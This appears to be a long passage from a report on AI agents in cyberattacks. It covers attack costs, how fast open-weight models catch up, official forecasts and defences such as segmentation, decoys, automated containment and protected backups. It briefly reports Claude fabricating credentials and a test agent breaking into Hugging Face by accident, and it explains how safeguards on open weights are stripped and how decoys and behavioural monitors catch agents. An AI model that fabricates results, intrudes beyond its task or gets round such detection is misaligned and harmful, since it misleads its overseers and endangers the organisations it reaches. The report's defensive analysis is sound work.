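The companies have commercial interests too. Unit 42's report recommends Palo Alto Networks products, AWS recommends some of its own services, and Anthropic argues that the abilities attackers misuse also make Claude crucial for defence. The reports can still be accurate, and Anthropic's even discloses that Claude fabricated credentials. But these interests are a reason to give more weight to direct records, such as the FortiGate attacker's notes, than to a company's estimate of how many people an attacker would have needed without AI.

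Press coverage can add further errors. CyberScoop wrote that the espionage group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of successful intrusions.

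## How much does automation raise the risk of attack?

AI agents raise the risk of attack mainly by making each attempt cheaper and faster, so attackers can try more targets. They also help people with less skill, but not as much as the size of some campaigns suggests. There is no good estimate of how many extra breaches this has caused.

### Skill, cost, speed and new capability

An agent could raise the risk of attack by letting less skilled people carry one out, lowering the cost of attacking each target, shortening the time an attack takes, or doing something that attackers couldn't do before. Koch uses the term "attack compression" for a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that a step of an intrusion requires. Compression can make attacks more common even if no new kind of attack appears.

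Of the ways automation could raise the risk of attack, lower cost per target has the best evidence. Testers have measured the cost of running agents, and records of the 2025 espionage campaign show that people spent minutes reviewing work that took agents hours. Agents save the most on steps that would otherwise need a person's judgement, because an ordinary script is even cheaper for repetitive work such as trying passwords.

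Speed matters because when a software maker announces a vulnerability and releases a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too and can exploit it on systems that haven't installed the fix. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment from May 2025, found that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. A company that installs fixes after seven days is exposed for two days if attackers need five days to produce an exploit, but for six days if they need only one.

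In one fast attack, a ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen token to gain control of a company's cloud systems within about three hours. But a skilled person with the same token might have been nearly as fast without AI, so such cases are weaker evidence of how much time AI saves.

The evidence is mixed on how far AI makes up for an attacker's lack of skill. The FortiGate attacker got into more than 600 devices with little expertise but struggled inside the networks behind them. The NCSC expected AI to help novices, "from a low base", to gather information and disrupt systems. Koch expects "capability packaging", in which criminals use services that bundle phishing, adapted exploits and advice on what to do after a break-in, but does not expect every petty criminal to become an advanced hacker. What a novice could do would then depend mostly on the quality of the package. In May 2026, Koch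 forecast that packaged agent workflows were 18 to 36 months away, but several operations that Anthropic disrupted by August 2026 already used ready-made frameworks, so part of the forecast came true early.

Tests provide much stronger evidence than real attacks that AI gives attackers new capabilities. The Astra models found their own way through AISI's Zero Energy range, while Anthropic reported that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on a type of attack new to defenders. Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The difference between tests and real attacks may not last, because the attackers in Anthropic's report were using weaker models than the ones that solved Zero Energy.

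### When does an attack pay?

An attacker who wants money should attack a target when

p × G > C,

where p is the probability of success, G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of the attempt. The break-even gain is C/p, and any target worth more than that is worth attacking.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives prices that can serve as C. A run of 100 million tokens on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. The two models got equally far on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step route. If each had a 1% chance of success against a real company, switching to GLM-5.2 would lower the break-even gain from $8,500 to $4,600, and a company worth $6,000 to a criminal would become worth attacking. The 1% is invented, and the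 true figure can't be estimated from progress on a range.

A low price per attempt does not help an attacker if the model rarely succeeds. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost only $1.19, but the model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the leading models of its time. To break even at the same gain per successful attack as GLM-5.2 ($4,600), DeepSeek V4-Pro would need to succeed about once in 3,900 attempts. An attack that cost $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra solve of Zero Energy, would need to succeed 3.7% of the time to break even at that gain.

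AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair always solved, so differences in success rate did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

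The model's price is only part of an attacker's cost. Someone also has to choose the target, check the agent's work and negotiate with the victim. Most ransomware victims don't pay, and some attackers risk arrest. The table adds these factors in turn, assuming two hours of labour at $50 an hour, a 31% chance that a victim pays (the share in Verizon's data), and a one in 1,000 chance per attempt of an arrest that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid. The last two rows give the payment needed from each victim who pays.

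| What the attacker counts | Break-even gain, Opus 4.5 | Break-even gain, GLM-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model run | $8,500 | $4,600 |
| Also labour | $18,500 | $14,600 |
| Also victims who don't pay | $59,700 | $47,100 |
| Also the risk of arrest | $382,000 | $370,000 |

Switching to the cheaper model nearly halves the break-even gain in the first row but lowers it by only 3% in the last. Replacing human labour could save much more. A human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which would cost $1,000 at the same $50 an hour. Neither of these two models finishes the range on its own, so they would not save the full $1,000, but newer models sometimes finish it.

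The costs and gains are different for some attackers. Criminals who steal login keys for AI services pay nothing for the model. Those who live where the police won't pursue them can mostly ignore the risk of arrest. State spies want information and may accept a financial loss to get it.

Lower attack costs matter most for smaller organisations. Koch argues that automated campaigns can include companies that once seemed too small to justify a tailored attack. These companies can suffer serious losses even when the attacker gains little. Koch cites a survey by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, in which 90% of small and medium-sized businesses said that a cyber security problem would seriously affect them within a week, and 57% said it could likely put them out of business.

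### How quickly do these abilities reach open-weight models?

The most capable models have so far been closed, so people can use them only through services that the developer controls. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind by matching each one to a closed model of similar capability and comparing their release dates.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

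AISI regards the range result as weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges. When a model stalls partway through a range, testers also can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep working on a long task.

The leading open-weight models look further behind on another test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes its ExploitBench results. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

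This is compatible with a lag of a few months, because even a short lag can mean a large difference in scores when the leading models improve quickly. In Irregular's tests of whole attacks, for example, the average success rate more than doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

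OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag did hold, an open-weight model would match it between about March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable cyber capability to reach open models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban accounts, improve safeguards and withdraw the model altogether. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) permanently gives up these options, because anyone can download the files, share them and run them on private computers where no one can monitor their use. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI notes that someone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests of the two open-weight models.

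Open weights also have benefits. Organisations can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their needs, and no provider can change or withdraw a model they depend on. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

Moonshot has tried to keep some of these benefits while reducing the risk. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the offensive cyber capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. Removing an ability should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because a user would have to train the ability back in. A determined group could still try, and how much harder it would be depends on how thoroughly Moonshot removed the ability.

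### Which official forecasts have held up?

In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to remain involved. UK intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a probability of roughly 25–35%. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely.

According to TechInformed, the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by international experts, found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The review also stated that no fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks had been reported.

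Newer test results soon made the finding about long sequences out of date. After Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in some of its April runs, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had network access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. By December, the Astra models had solved the much harder Zero Energy and could repair their own tools.

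The claim that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack has held up better. The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident of testing, not an attack that someone ordered, and people still generally chose the targets in the criminal and state-linked cases. Tests have shown most of the capability that the NCSC's 2025 forecast considered unlikely, though not against active defenders, but attackers have mostly kept people involved.

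In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC also expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones. The attacks reported since then are consistent with this.

In autumn 2026, the NCSC extended its outlook to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and its annual review. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the agency considers it highly likely (80–90% on the same scale) that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, such as electricity or water. It considers it equally likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then.

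These forecasts could come true without full automation. A single ransomware attack with AI-powered malware would fulfil the first, even if people ran most of it. If Anthropic's attributions are right, state use has already begun, so the second depends on how soon it becomes routine. Neither forecast covers how much damage the attacks would do.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), less than a month after the annual review. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The agency also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet its recommended security standards. It did not take the results as proof that AI can reliably break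 into any hardened organisation.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly warned that AI would reshape both attack and defence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The agencies also said advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how quickly organisations can act on what AI finds.

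Attackers benefit because repairs are slow. Defenders have to close every way into a system, since an intruder needs only one, and finding a flaw is often quicker than fixing it everywhere. A hospital may be unable to switch off a machine for an update, and some old systems no longer get updates at all. Attackers don't face these delays, and they don't have to worry much about breaking things.

Defensive AI reaches organisations unevenly. In 2025, the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It expected a "digital divide", with some systems keeping pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion falling behind. Verizon's figures show that a growing share of breaches begin with an exploited vulnerability. This is consistent with an increasing advantage for attackers, but the figures don't show how much of the growth came from AI.

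Defenders have better information and more control than attackers. They can inspect their own code and settings, and test their systems openly and as often as they like. One fix from a software maker can protect every customer who installs it. An intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network without being noticed, and the defender can redesign that network to make this harder. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* calls this an ability to "shape the battlefield", which helps only if defenders maintain strong basic security.

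Vetted defenders can also use a leading model to look for weaknesses while only its developer offers it, before an open-weight equivalent exists. For this reason, AISI calls the lag of open-weight models a "preparation time". The lag has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, which reduces defenders' advantage.

There is evidence that AI can find and fix vulnerabilities for defenders. TechInformed reports that AI systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and fixed 43 in the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the contest did not test how quickly real organisations would install the fixes.

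In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of narrow challenges in evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In vulnerability research and exploitation, the success rate rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. If evasion continues to improve more slowly than the ability to break in, monitoring will remain useful even against very capable agents, provided someone responds to alerts before the intruder has finished. The NCSC also thinks that present attacks by such agents would probably be detectable.

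In the next year or two, attackers will probably gain more against organisations that are slow to install fixes and have no one watching their networks. Organisations that use AI to find weaknesses and can repair them quickly may become safer. The overall balance depends on how many organisations are in each group and how much critical infrastructure relies on systems that are hard to update.

### Is weak basic security the real cause?

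Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, mostly blames old weaknesses for cyber incidents. In June 2026, he said that too many significant incidents happen "because the fundamentals are not in place", according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In November, he warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents but said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that he blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale.

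The NCSC's incident records fit this view. In the year to August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and rated 80 as nationally significant. Constantin reports that most successful attacks exploited known flaws in internet-facing systems, used stolen login details or deceived staff. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote-access service.

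The 88% figure is less informative than it looks because an attack on a public-facing application can involve either a flaw that the victim should have fixed years ago or a zero-day that nobody could have fixed. The categories also describe only how an intruder got in, so an AI agent that logs in with a stolen password counts as misuse of a valid account, just as a person would.

Weak security and AI can both contribute to the number of break-ins. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations, 200 have a weakness that would let an intruder in. If attackers test a random 5% of the organisations each year, they will break into about ten. If cheaper agents let them test 50%, they will break into about 100, even though no organisation has become weaker. Cutting the number of vulnerable organisations to 20 would then bring the total back to about ten.

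In that case, the extra 90 break-ins needed both the agents and the weaknesses. Horne's emphasis makes sense as advice, because an organisation can fix its own systems but can't control what attackers use. It is less helpful for deciding whether AI has raised the risk, because a weakness that was fairly safe to ignore when few people were looking may now be found within days.

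## How can organisations block or slow automated intrusions?

Organisations can prevent most of the automated intrusions reported so far by removing the weaknesses agents look for. They can limit the damage from the rest by slowing the intruder and responding quickly. No published test has yet combined all of these defences against the strongest models.

Most of the defences are old, but agents change how much each one matters. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency found that agents work faster than people without such tools, search more exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run, but that they exploited no new kinds of weakness.

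### Fewer systems exposed to the internet

An outside intruder starts with the machines they can reach from the internet, so the first defence is to make fewer machines reachable. An organisation can disconnect systems that don't need to be online and put many others behind a gateway that checks who is connecting. New Zealand's government cyber security agency, the NCSC, advises starting with a list of all systems that shows which are reachable. It singles out administrators' login pages, old systems and the computers that run physical equipment.

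Obscurity used to give some protection because few attackers would bother to look for a forgotten test server. An agent can check everything, and the NCSC says a forgotten key or unprotected interface that might have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

Organisations can reduce their risk by exposing fewer systems, even if each one is fairly safe. Suppose each exposed system has a 2% chance of developing a usable weakness in a given month, independently of the others. An organisation with 40 exposed systems then has a 55% chance of at least one such weakness that month. Cutting the number to ten lowers the chance to 18%.

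The main difficulty is that owners often don't know what they have exposed. In November 2026, after cyber incidents in refrigeration systems across the EU, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) cited 10,300 exposed fridges worldwide as a reason to make fewer devices reachable from the internet. Some systems, such as a shop's website, also have to be public. The gateway is exposed too, and the FortiGate attacker got in through this kind of device, so gateways need the login defences described earlier, especially a second factor or passkeys. Reducing exposure doesn't stop phishing, because an employee lets the intruder in.

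### Dividing the network

Once inside a network, an intruder looks for other machines. Segmentation limits how many they can reach by dividing the network into zones and restricting connections between them. In an undivided network of 100 machines, an intruder who controls one can try to connect to the other 99. If the network is split into ten zones of ten, the intruder can directly reach only nine others, plus any that the rules between zones allow. Segmentation also gives defenders a small number of crossing points to watch.

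Network segmentation should be particularly useful against agents, because an agent that can reach fewer machines gets fewer hints about what to try next. The agent can still probe the connections between segments for hours, so segmentation is more likely to slow an attack than stop it.

Dividing a network into zones fails when the rules between zones are too permissive or wrong. In AISI's Zero Energy range, according to Zorz, a misconfigured router helped the models by letting their connections pass as internal ones. That network would have looked well divided on a diagram, so owners need to test whether the rules actually keep a machine in one zone out of another. They also need to make internal services check identity even when a connection seems to come from inside.

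Shared passwords also undo segmentation. If the same administrator login works in every zone, an intruder who steals it can move between zones by logging in.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access they need, to limit what an intruder can do with a stolen login. A payroll clerk's account should open the payroll system but not the customer database, and an administrator should use a powerful account only for tasks that require it.

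Agents make excess permissions more dangerous because they can try each stolen login on every system they find. The ShinyHunters affiliate who took over a company's cloud systems started with one developer's token. A token restricted to a single task would have been much less useful to the attacker.

Programs have logins too, including the AI agents that companies increasingly run. Koch recommends listing these agents, restricting their permissions and monitoring them, because an attacker who takes over an agent can use whatever access it has.

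In practice, people collect access as they change jobs, and managers rarely ask to have any removed. Some vulnerabilities also let an intruder bypass limits on an account. Koch describes *Copy Fail*, a 2026 Linux flaw that an attacker could not exploit over the internet by itself, but that let a user with few rights take full control of a machine. Restricting accounts therefore works only if the software that enforces the restrictions is sound.

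### Detecting behaviour instead of known tools

Security software has traditionally relied on signatures, descriptions of known threats such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of an attacker's server. Checking for signatures takes little computing power and causes few false alarms. It still catches attackers who reuse old malware, but it has two weaknesses against agents.

Koch cites a figure from the security firm CrowdStrike that 81% of hands-on intrusions involved no malware. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the same remote-control program as the IT department leaves no malicious file for security products to detect. When attackers do need their own programs, a model can write new ones, as it did for the FortiGate attacker, or rebuild old ones until security products miss them.

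Behavioural detection looks for unusual activity, whatever tool produces it. A receptionist's computer that suddenly tries to connect to every server is suspicious, even if each attempt is harmless on its own. So is an account that normally opens 20 files a day but one night copies 5,000.

Agents are often easy to notice because searching exhaustively produces many failed attempts. The NCSC described the activity of current agent frameworks as noisy, which is consistent with the distinctive traces that Dekel and Fakterman found.

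Some traces are more useful to a defender than others. AWS recovered notes in which the FortiGate attacker recorded repeated failures, and failures like these would show up in a victim's logs as they happened. The files that an agent exposed in Unit 42's earlier case helped investigators but would not have alerted a victim. Google's clues that a model wrote a zero-day exploit were mostly in the style of the code, including comments that an attacker could delete in seconds.

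Patterns of activity are better evidence than the style of the code, at least for catching an intrusion in progress. But they may become less useful. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be designed for stealth, and a patient attacker can tell an agent to slow down.

Behavioural detection also needs records to analyse and a baseline of normal activity. Legitimate backup programs and administrators' scripts access many machines quickly, much as an intruder does. If a company has 20,000 user sessions a day and its detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff will face 600 false alarms in a 30-day month and could easily miss the alert for a single real intrusion.

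### Automated containment

An alert helps only if someone acts on it before the intruder finishes. ARTEX, an agent framework tracked by Google and Mandiant, appeared in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some intrusions these attackers gained powerful accounts within hours of first targeting the victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls such intrusions "machine-speed".

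Automated containment lets software take the first step. It can disconnect a machine, suspend an account or end a session while a person investigates.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) measured how quickly a decoy can trigger a block. The test network contained a fake login service that no genuine user had a reason to use. The simulated attacker also held a valid login token that would have let it into the real service. When it tried the fake login, an alert prompted a gateway to cut it off. The gateway refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login attempt, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This is a single measurement on a small network without real traffic, but even a response a thousand times slower would take only about five minutes.

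Deciding when to act is harder than acting quickly. Automatic suspension based on the invented detector above would lock out 600 innocent users for each intruder. An attacker might also trigger false alarms on purpose to shut down a service, just as someone can lock an owner out of an account by entering wrong passwords. Automatic steps should therefore be narrow and easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's gateway, for example, blocked only the client concerned, for 15 minutes. Cutting off a whole hospital ward's computers needs much stronger evidence than ending one user's session.

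AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists automated response among the ways AI could help defenders, and Futurescot reports that the NCSC envisages defensive agents that detect and contain breaches by themselves. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can move on to another victim, but a defender's agent that crashes one has caused the harm it was meant to prevent. Simple rules, such as ending a session when someone uses a decoy password, carry less of this risk than an agent that chooses its own response.

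### Decoys

A decoy system, or honeypot, is a fake machine or service that exists only to attract intruders. A decoy credential is a fake password or key left where an intruder might find it. Honest users have no reason to touch either, so even a single use is strong evidence of an intrusion. Decoys therefore avoid most of the false alarms that behavioural detection causes.

Ghifiardi tested whether AI agents fall for decoys. The target was a mock database with a real weakness, a debugging page that leaked a working key. In an exploratory trial with decoys placed beside this weakness, an agent built on a small language model (9.7 billion parameters) ignored them all, took the real key and copied the records in six requests. It behaved the same way in both decoy set-ups, each of which was run once.

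Ghifiardi then ran a controlled experiment of 60 sessions with an even smaller model, which had four billion parameters. The leak remained in 20 sessions, was removed in 20, and was replaced with a decoy key in 20. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the other 40, so the decoy prevented no measurable theft beyond what removing the leak did. It did help detect the attacker, whom the gateway identified and cut off in 19 of the 20 decoy sessions.

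The experiment's setup favours the simple fix because there was only one weakness and the agent knew where to look. Owners of real systems often don't know which weakness an intruder will find.

In a study by Roh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code before an attack, predicted up to ten places an attacker might target, and planned decoy pages and credentials. It was not given the application's actual vulnerability. During the attack, if anyone used a decoy or attacked a predicted weak point, ordinary software sent all their later requests to a shadow copy of the application that held only fake secrets. Planning cost about $2 per application.

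The team tested two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 itself and ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team had developed the defence on the first 40 tasks, and the last 20 were new.

| Attacker and tasks | Real system compromised, no defence | Real system compromised, with decoys and shadow copy | Exploit worked only on the copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8, 40 development tasks | 26 | 5 | not reported |
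| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The defence mostly redirected ARTEX's exploits instead of preventing them. It typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, within half a minute. The remaining danger is that an exploit works before the defence identifies ARTEX. Each task had only one run, and nine of the 40 ARTEX runs with the defence were missing or invalid. ARTEX compromised none of the 30 tasks where it had succeeded without a defence and the defended run was valid, but this result is consistent with a true compromise rate as high as 11.6%.

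Roh and colleagues did not compare their method with blocking each attacker at the same moment, so the shadow copy's added benefit is unknown. In the experiment, the software could also identify which requests came from the same attacker, which is harder on a public website. A simulated ordinary visitor was never sent to the shadow copy in 117 runs, but it only followed links and did not log in, search or upload files.

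Roh and colleagues describe two other experiments, which had mixed results. *AgentTrap* placed decoys beside the real weakness and reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%, which is consistent with Ghifiardi's exploratory trial. *AgentSnare* lured agents to a decoy machine, and none compromised the real target on 15 tasks, even though it stayed reachable. How convincing a decoy is and where it is placed may matter more than whether the real target stays reachable.

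Decoys can also mislead an attacker about what it has stolen. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, while Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 runs. Stronger agents might be harder to fool, but this is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only two attackers, and they had different instructions.

All the models in these two studies were less than a year old, but none was among the strongest available by late 2026. Ghifiardi's models were small enough to run on one computer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is from the same family as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which trailed the best closed models in AISI's comparison, and Opus 4.8 predates Anthropic's latest generation of models. Nobody has published a comparable test with the Astra models.

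The assumption that only intruders touch decoys is less safe when a company uses AI agents for ordinary work. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but chose the decoy and lost its access.

### Backups an intruder can't alter

Backups let an organisation rebuild its systems after an intruder has encrypted or wiped them, so ransomware groups target backups too. If an administrator's account can delete every copy, an intruder who takes over that account can do the same.

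A protected backup is either physically disconnected or kept in storage that prevents anyone from changing or deleting it until a set date. Its login should be separate from those of the main network. Such a copy still works when every other defence has failed, whether the intruder was a person or an agent. It is more valuable against fast intrusions, because there may be no time to disconnect backups after an alert.

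Backups must go back to before the intrusion began. If an intruder has been in the network for 30 days and the organisation keeps backups for only 14, every copy may contain the intruder's changes. Staff also need to practise restoring backups, since one that takes three weeks to restore won't save a business that can survive only one week without its systems. Koch lists restoration exercises alongside tested backups for this reason.

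Organisations can reduce the harm from extortionists who threaten to publish stolen data by limiting how much sensitive data they keep and deleting what they no longer need. Backups don't prevent stolen data from being published.

### The NCSC's advice of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC asked organisations to act in three areas. KBY Technologies describes them in order of priority.

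The NCSC's top priority is systems that can be reached from the internet. It advises organisations to take offline any that don't need to be exposed and to put many of the rest behind identity checks or a company VPN, a private connection for staff. For anything still exposed, organisations should ask whether they know about it, can maintain it fast enough, can spot suspicious activity on it, and can isolate and recover it. The NCSC wants fixes installed within hours instead of days, which is demanding.

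If an organisation can't scan, patch or monitor an old internet-facing system, it should plan to replace or remove it, and assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. Many organisations have instead recorded such machines as an accepted risk and left them running.

The rest of the network is the third priority. The NCSC recommends passkeys where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere, starting with administrators and remote access. It also asks organisations to test their backups, rehearse their response to an incident and remove unsupported software.

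The agency acknowledges that little of this is new apart from the pace and how much old risk it considers tolerable. Its order of priority fits its own incident records, in which attackers often enter through known flaws in internet-facing systems. Zero Energy is more relevant to the third area, because the models started with access to internal services and succeeded there. An organisation that secured only its internet-facing systems would address the most common way in, but not the skill the models showed in the test.

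Moving systems behind a VPN also concentrates the risk. One gateway is easier to maintain than 40 separate servers, but a flaw in the gateway may expose all of them. Organisations therefore still need to divide the network behind it.

### Do the basics suffice?

The NCSC wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a week before its December advice, that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Attackers' failures support this. Patched services and closed connections repeatedly stopped the FortiGate attacker, and the agent in Unit 42's DeepSeek case did not get into any system. Even the more capable models that reached real systems during companies' tests in summer 2026 mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

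Zero Energy is the strongest evidence that basic security measures may not be enough. The Astra models solved it in every completed run, although it had more protection than many companies have. A company could take most of the basic measures and still have a network like that one.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different attackers. The NCSC described incidents up to November 2026, in which attackers mostly used cheap open models or commercial ones accessed through resellers. AISI tested newer models with their safeguards switched off. If open-weight models reach a similar level in 2027, as the NCSC expects, the first finding may no longer apply.

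Zero Energy also lacked some of the basics, including recent security updates and, most importantly, anyone monitoring for intrusions. The result is good evidence that basic prevention may not be enough against the best models, but the test did not examine basic prevention combined with monitoring and a prompt response.

Hardening a network would still matter even if it could not stop an AI agent, because the extra hours of work would give defenders more chances to notice the intrusion. On a network with few obstacles, the agent might finish before anyone had read the first alert. Prevention and detection therefore depend on each other more than they did against human intruders, because an agent can work without sleep.

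### Small organisations

Koch notes that small and medium-sized firms often have no round-the-clock monitoring. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. If a firm's only IT person leaves at 17:30 on Friday and returns at 9:00 on Monday, an intruder has 63.5 hours, which is longer than the median Zero Energy run of either Astra model.

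Small firms are better off with defences that work when no one is on duty. They can use fewer systems, turn on automatic updates, require passkeys, keep a protected backup and let software suspend an account when there is strong evidence that it has been compromised. *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, from the NI Cyber Security Centre, also recommends a tested response plan. For a firm of ten people, one page may be enough if it lists who can disconnect the systems, whom to call and how to reach everyone without email.

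Suppliers can build many of these defences into their products as defaults for all customers. A firewall could arrive with its management page closed to the internet and a second factor required. Either setting would have blocked the password guessing that opened more than 600 FortiGate devices, which were presumably exposed because their owners never changed the settings. An online storage service could keep deleted files for 30 days and prevent a newly logged-in administrator from shortening that period. Defaults reach customers who will never read a security guide, but a supplier may lose sales to competitors if they make its product harder to set up.

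A firm can also pay a managed service to watch its network. One night team can serve hundreds of customers and can spot attacks on one customer before they reach another. The firm should agree in advance on what the provider may disconnect without asking. Otherwise, the provider has to wait for approval while an overnight attack continues.

A break-in at a supplier can also expose its customers. In the ShinyHunters operation, attackers took data on about 200 customers of one software provider. Roh and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by Microsoft on a state-backed campaign in which ARTEX helped attackers compromise a supplier to reach other targets. A managed service needs powerful access to its customers' networks, so least privilege matters even more for its accounts than for the customers' own. Customers can ask for a separate login for each network, with a second factor and a record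 of every use.

ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that the UK's NCSC and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are developing *Cyber Shield*, which would use AI agents to find and reduce cyber risks nationally. It could help organisations that will never have a security team, but it is still a blueprint, so they can't use it yet.

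## Can defenders use AI to find and fix weaknesses first?

Defenders using AI now find flaws faster than they can fix them. Whether they stay ahead of attackers depends mostly on how quickly software makers can check reports and write fixes, and on how quickly everyone else installs them.

### From discovery to installation

Attackers can exploit a software flaw in a system until the system's owner installs a fix. Before that can happen, someone has to find and report the flaw, and the software's maintainers have to confirm the report and write and release the fix. Attackers can also study a released fix to work out what the flaw was, and Google has described them using language models to do this, according to an Associated Press story by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

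The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. A developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, and nobody could show how an attacker would use it. The security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software, making websites easier to crash or forcing changes to many add-ons. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

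AI-assisted research then made the danger clear. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and 12 days later reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The fix came out 71 days later, on 21 October, although the Foundation's security staff had made it their top priority throughout.

Installation was even slower. The biggest web hosts received fixes before the public release, and *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) credits this with helping to avert a wave of mass attacks. The flaws were also hard to exploit, which helped. But nine days after the release, millions of websites and servers still lacked the fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell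 whether it had installed.

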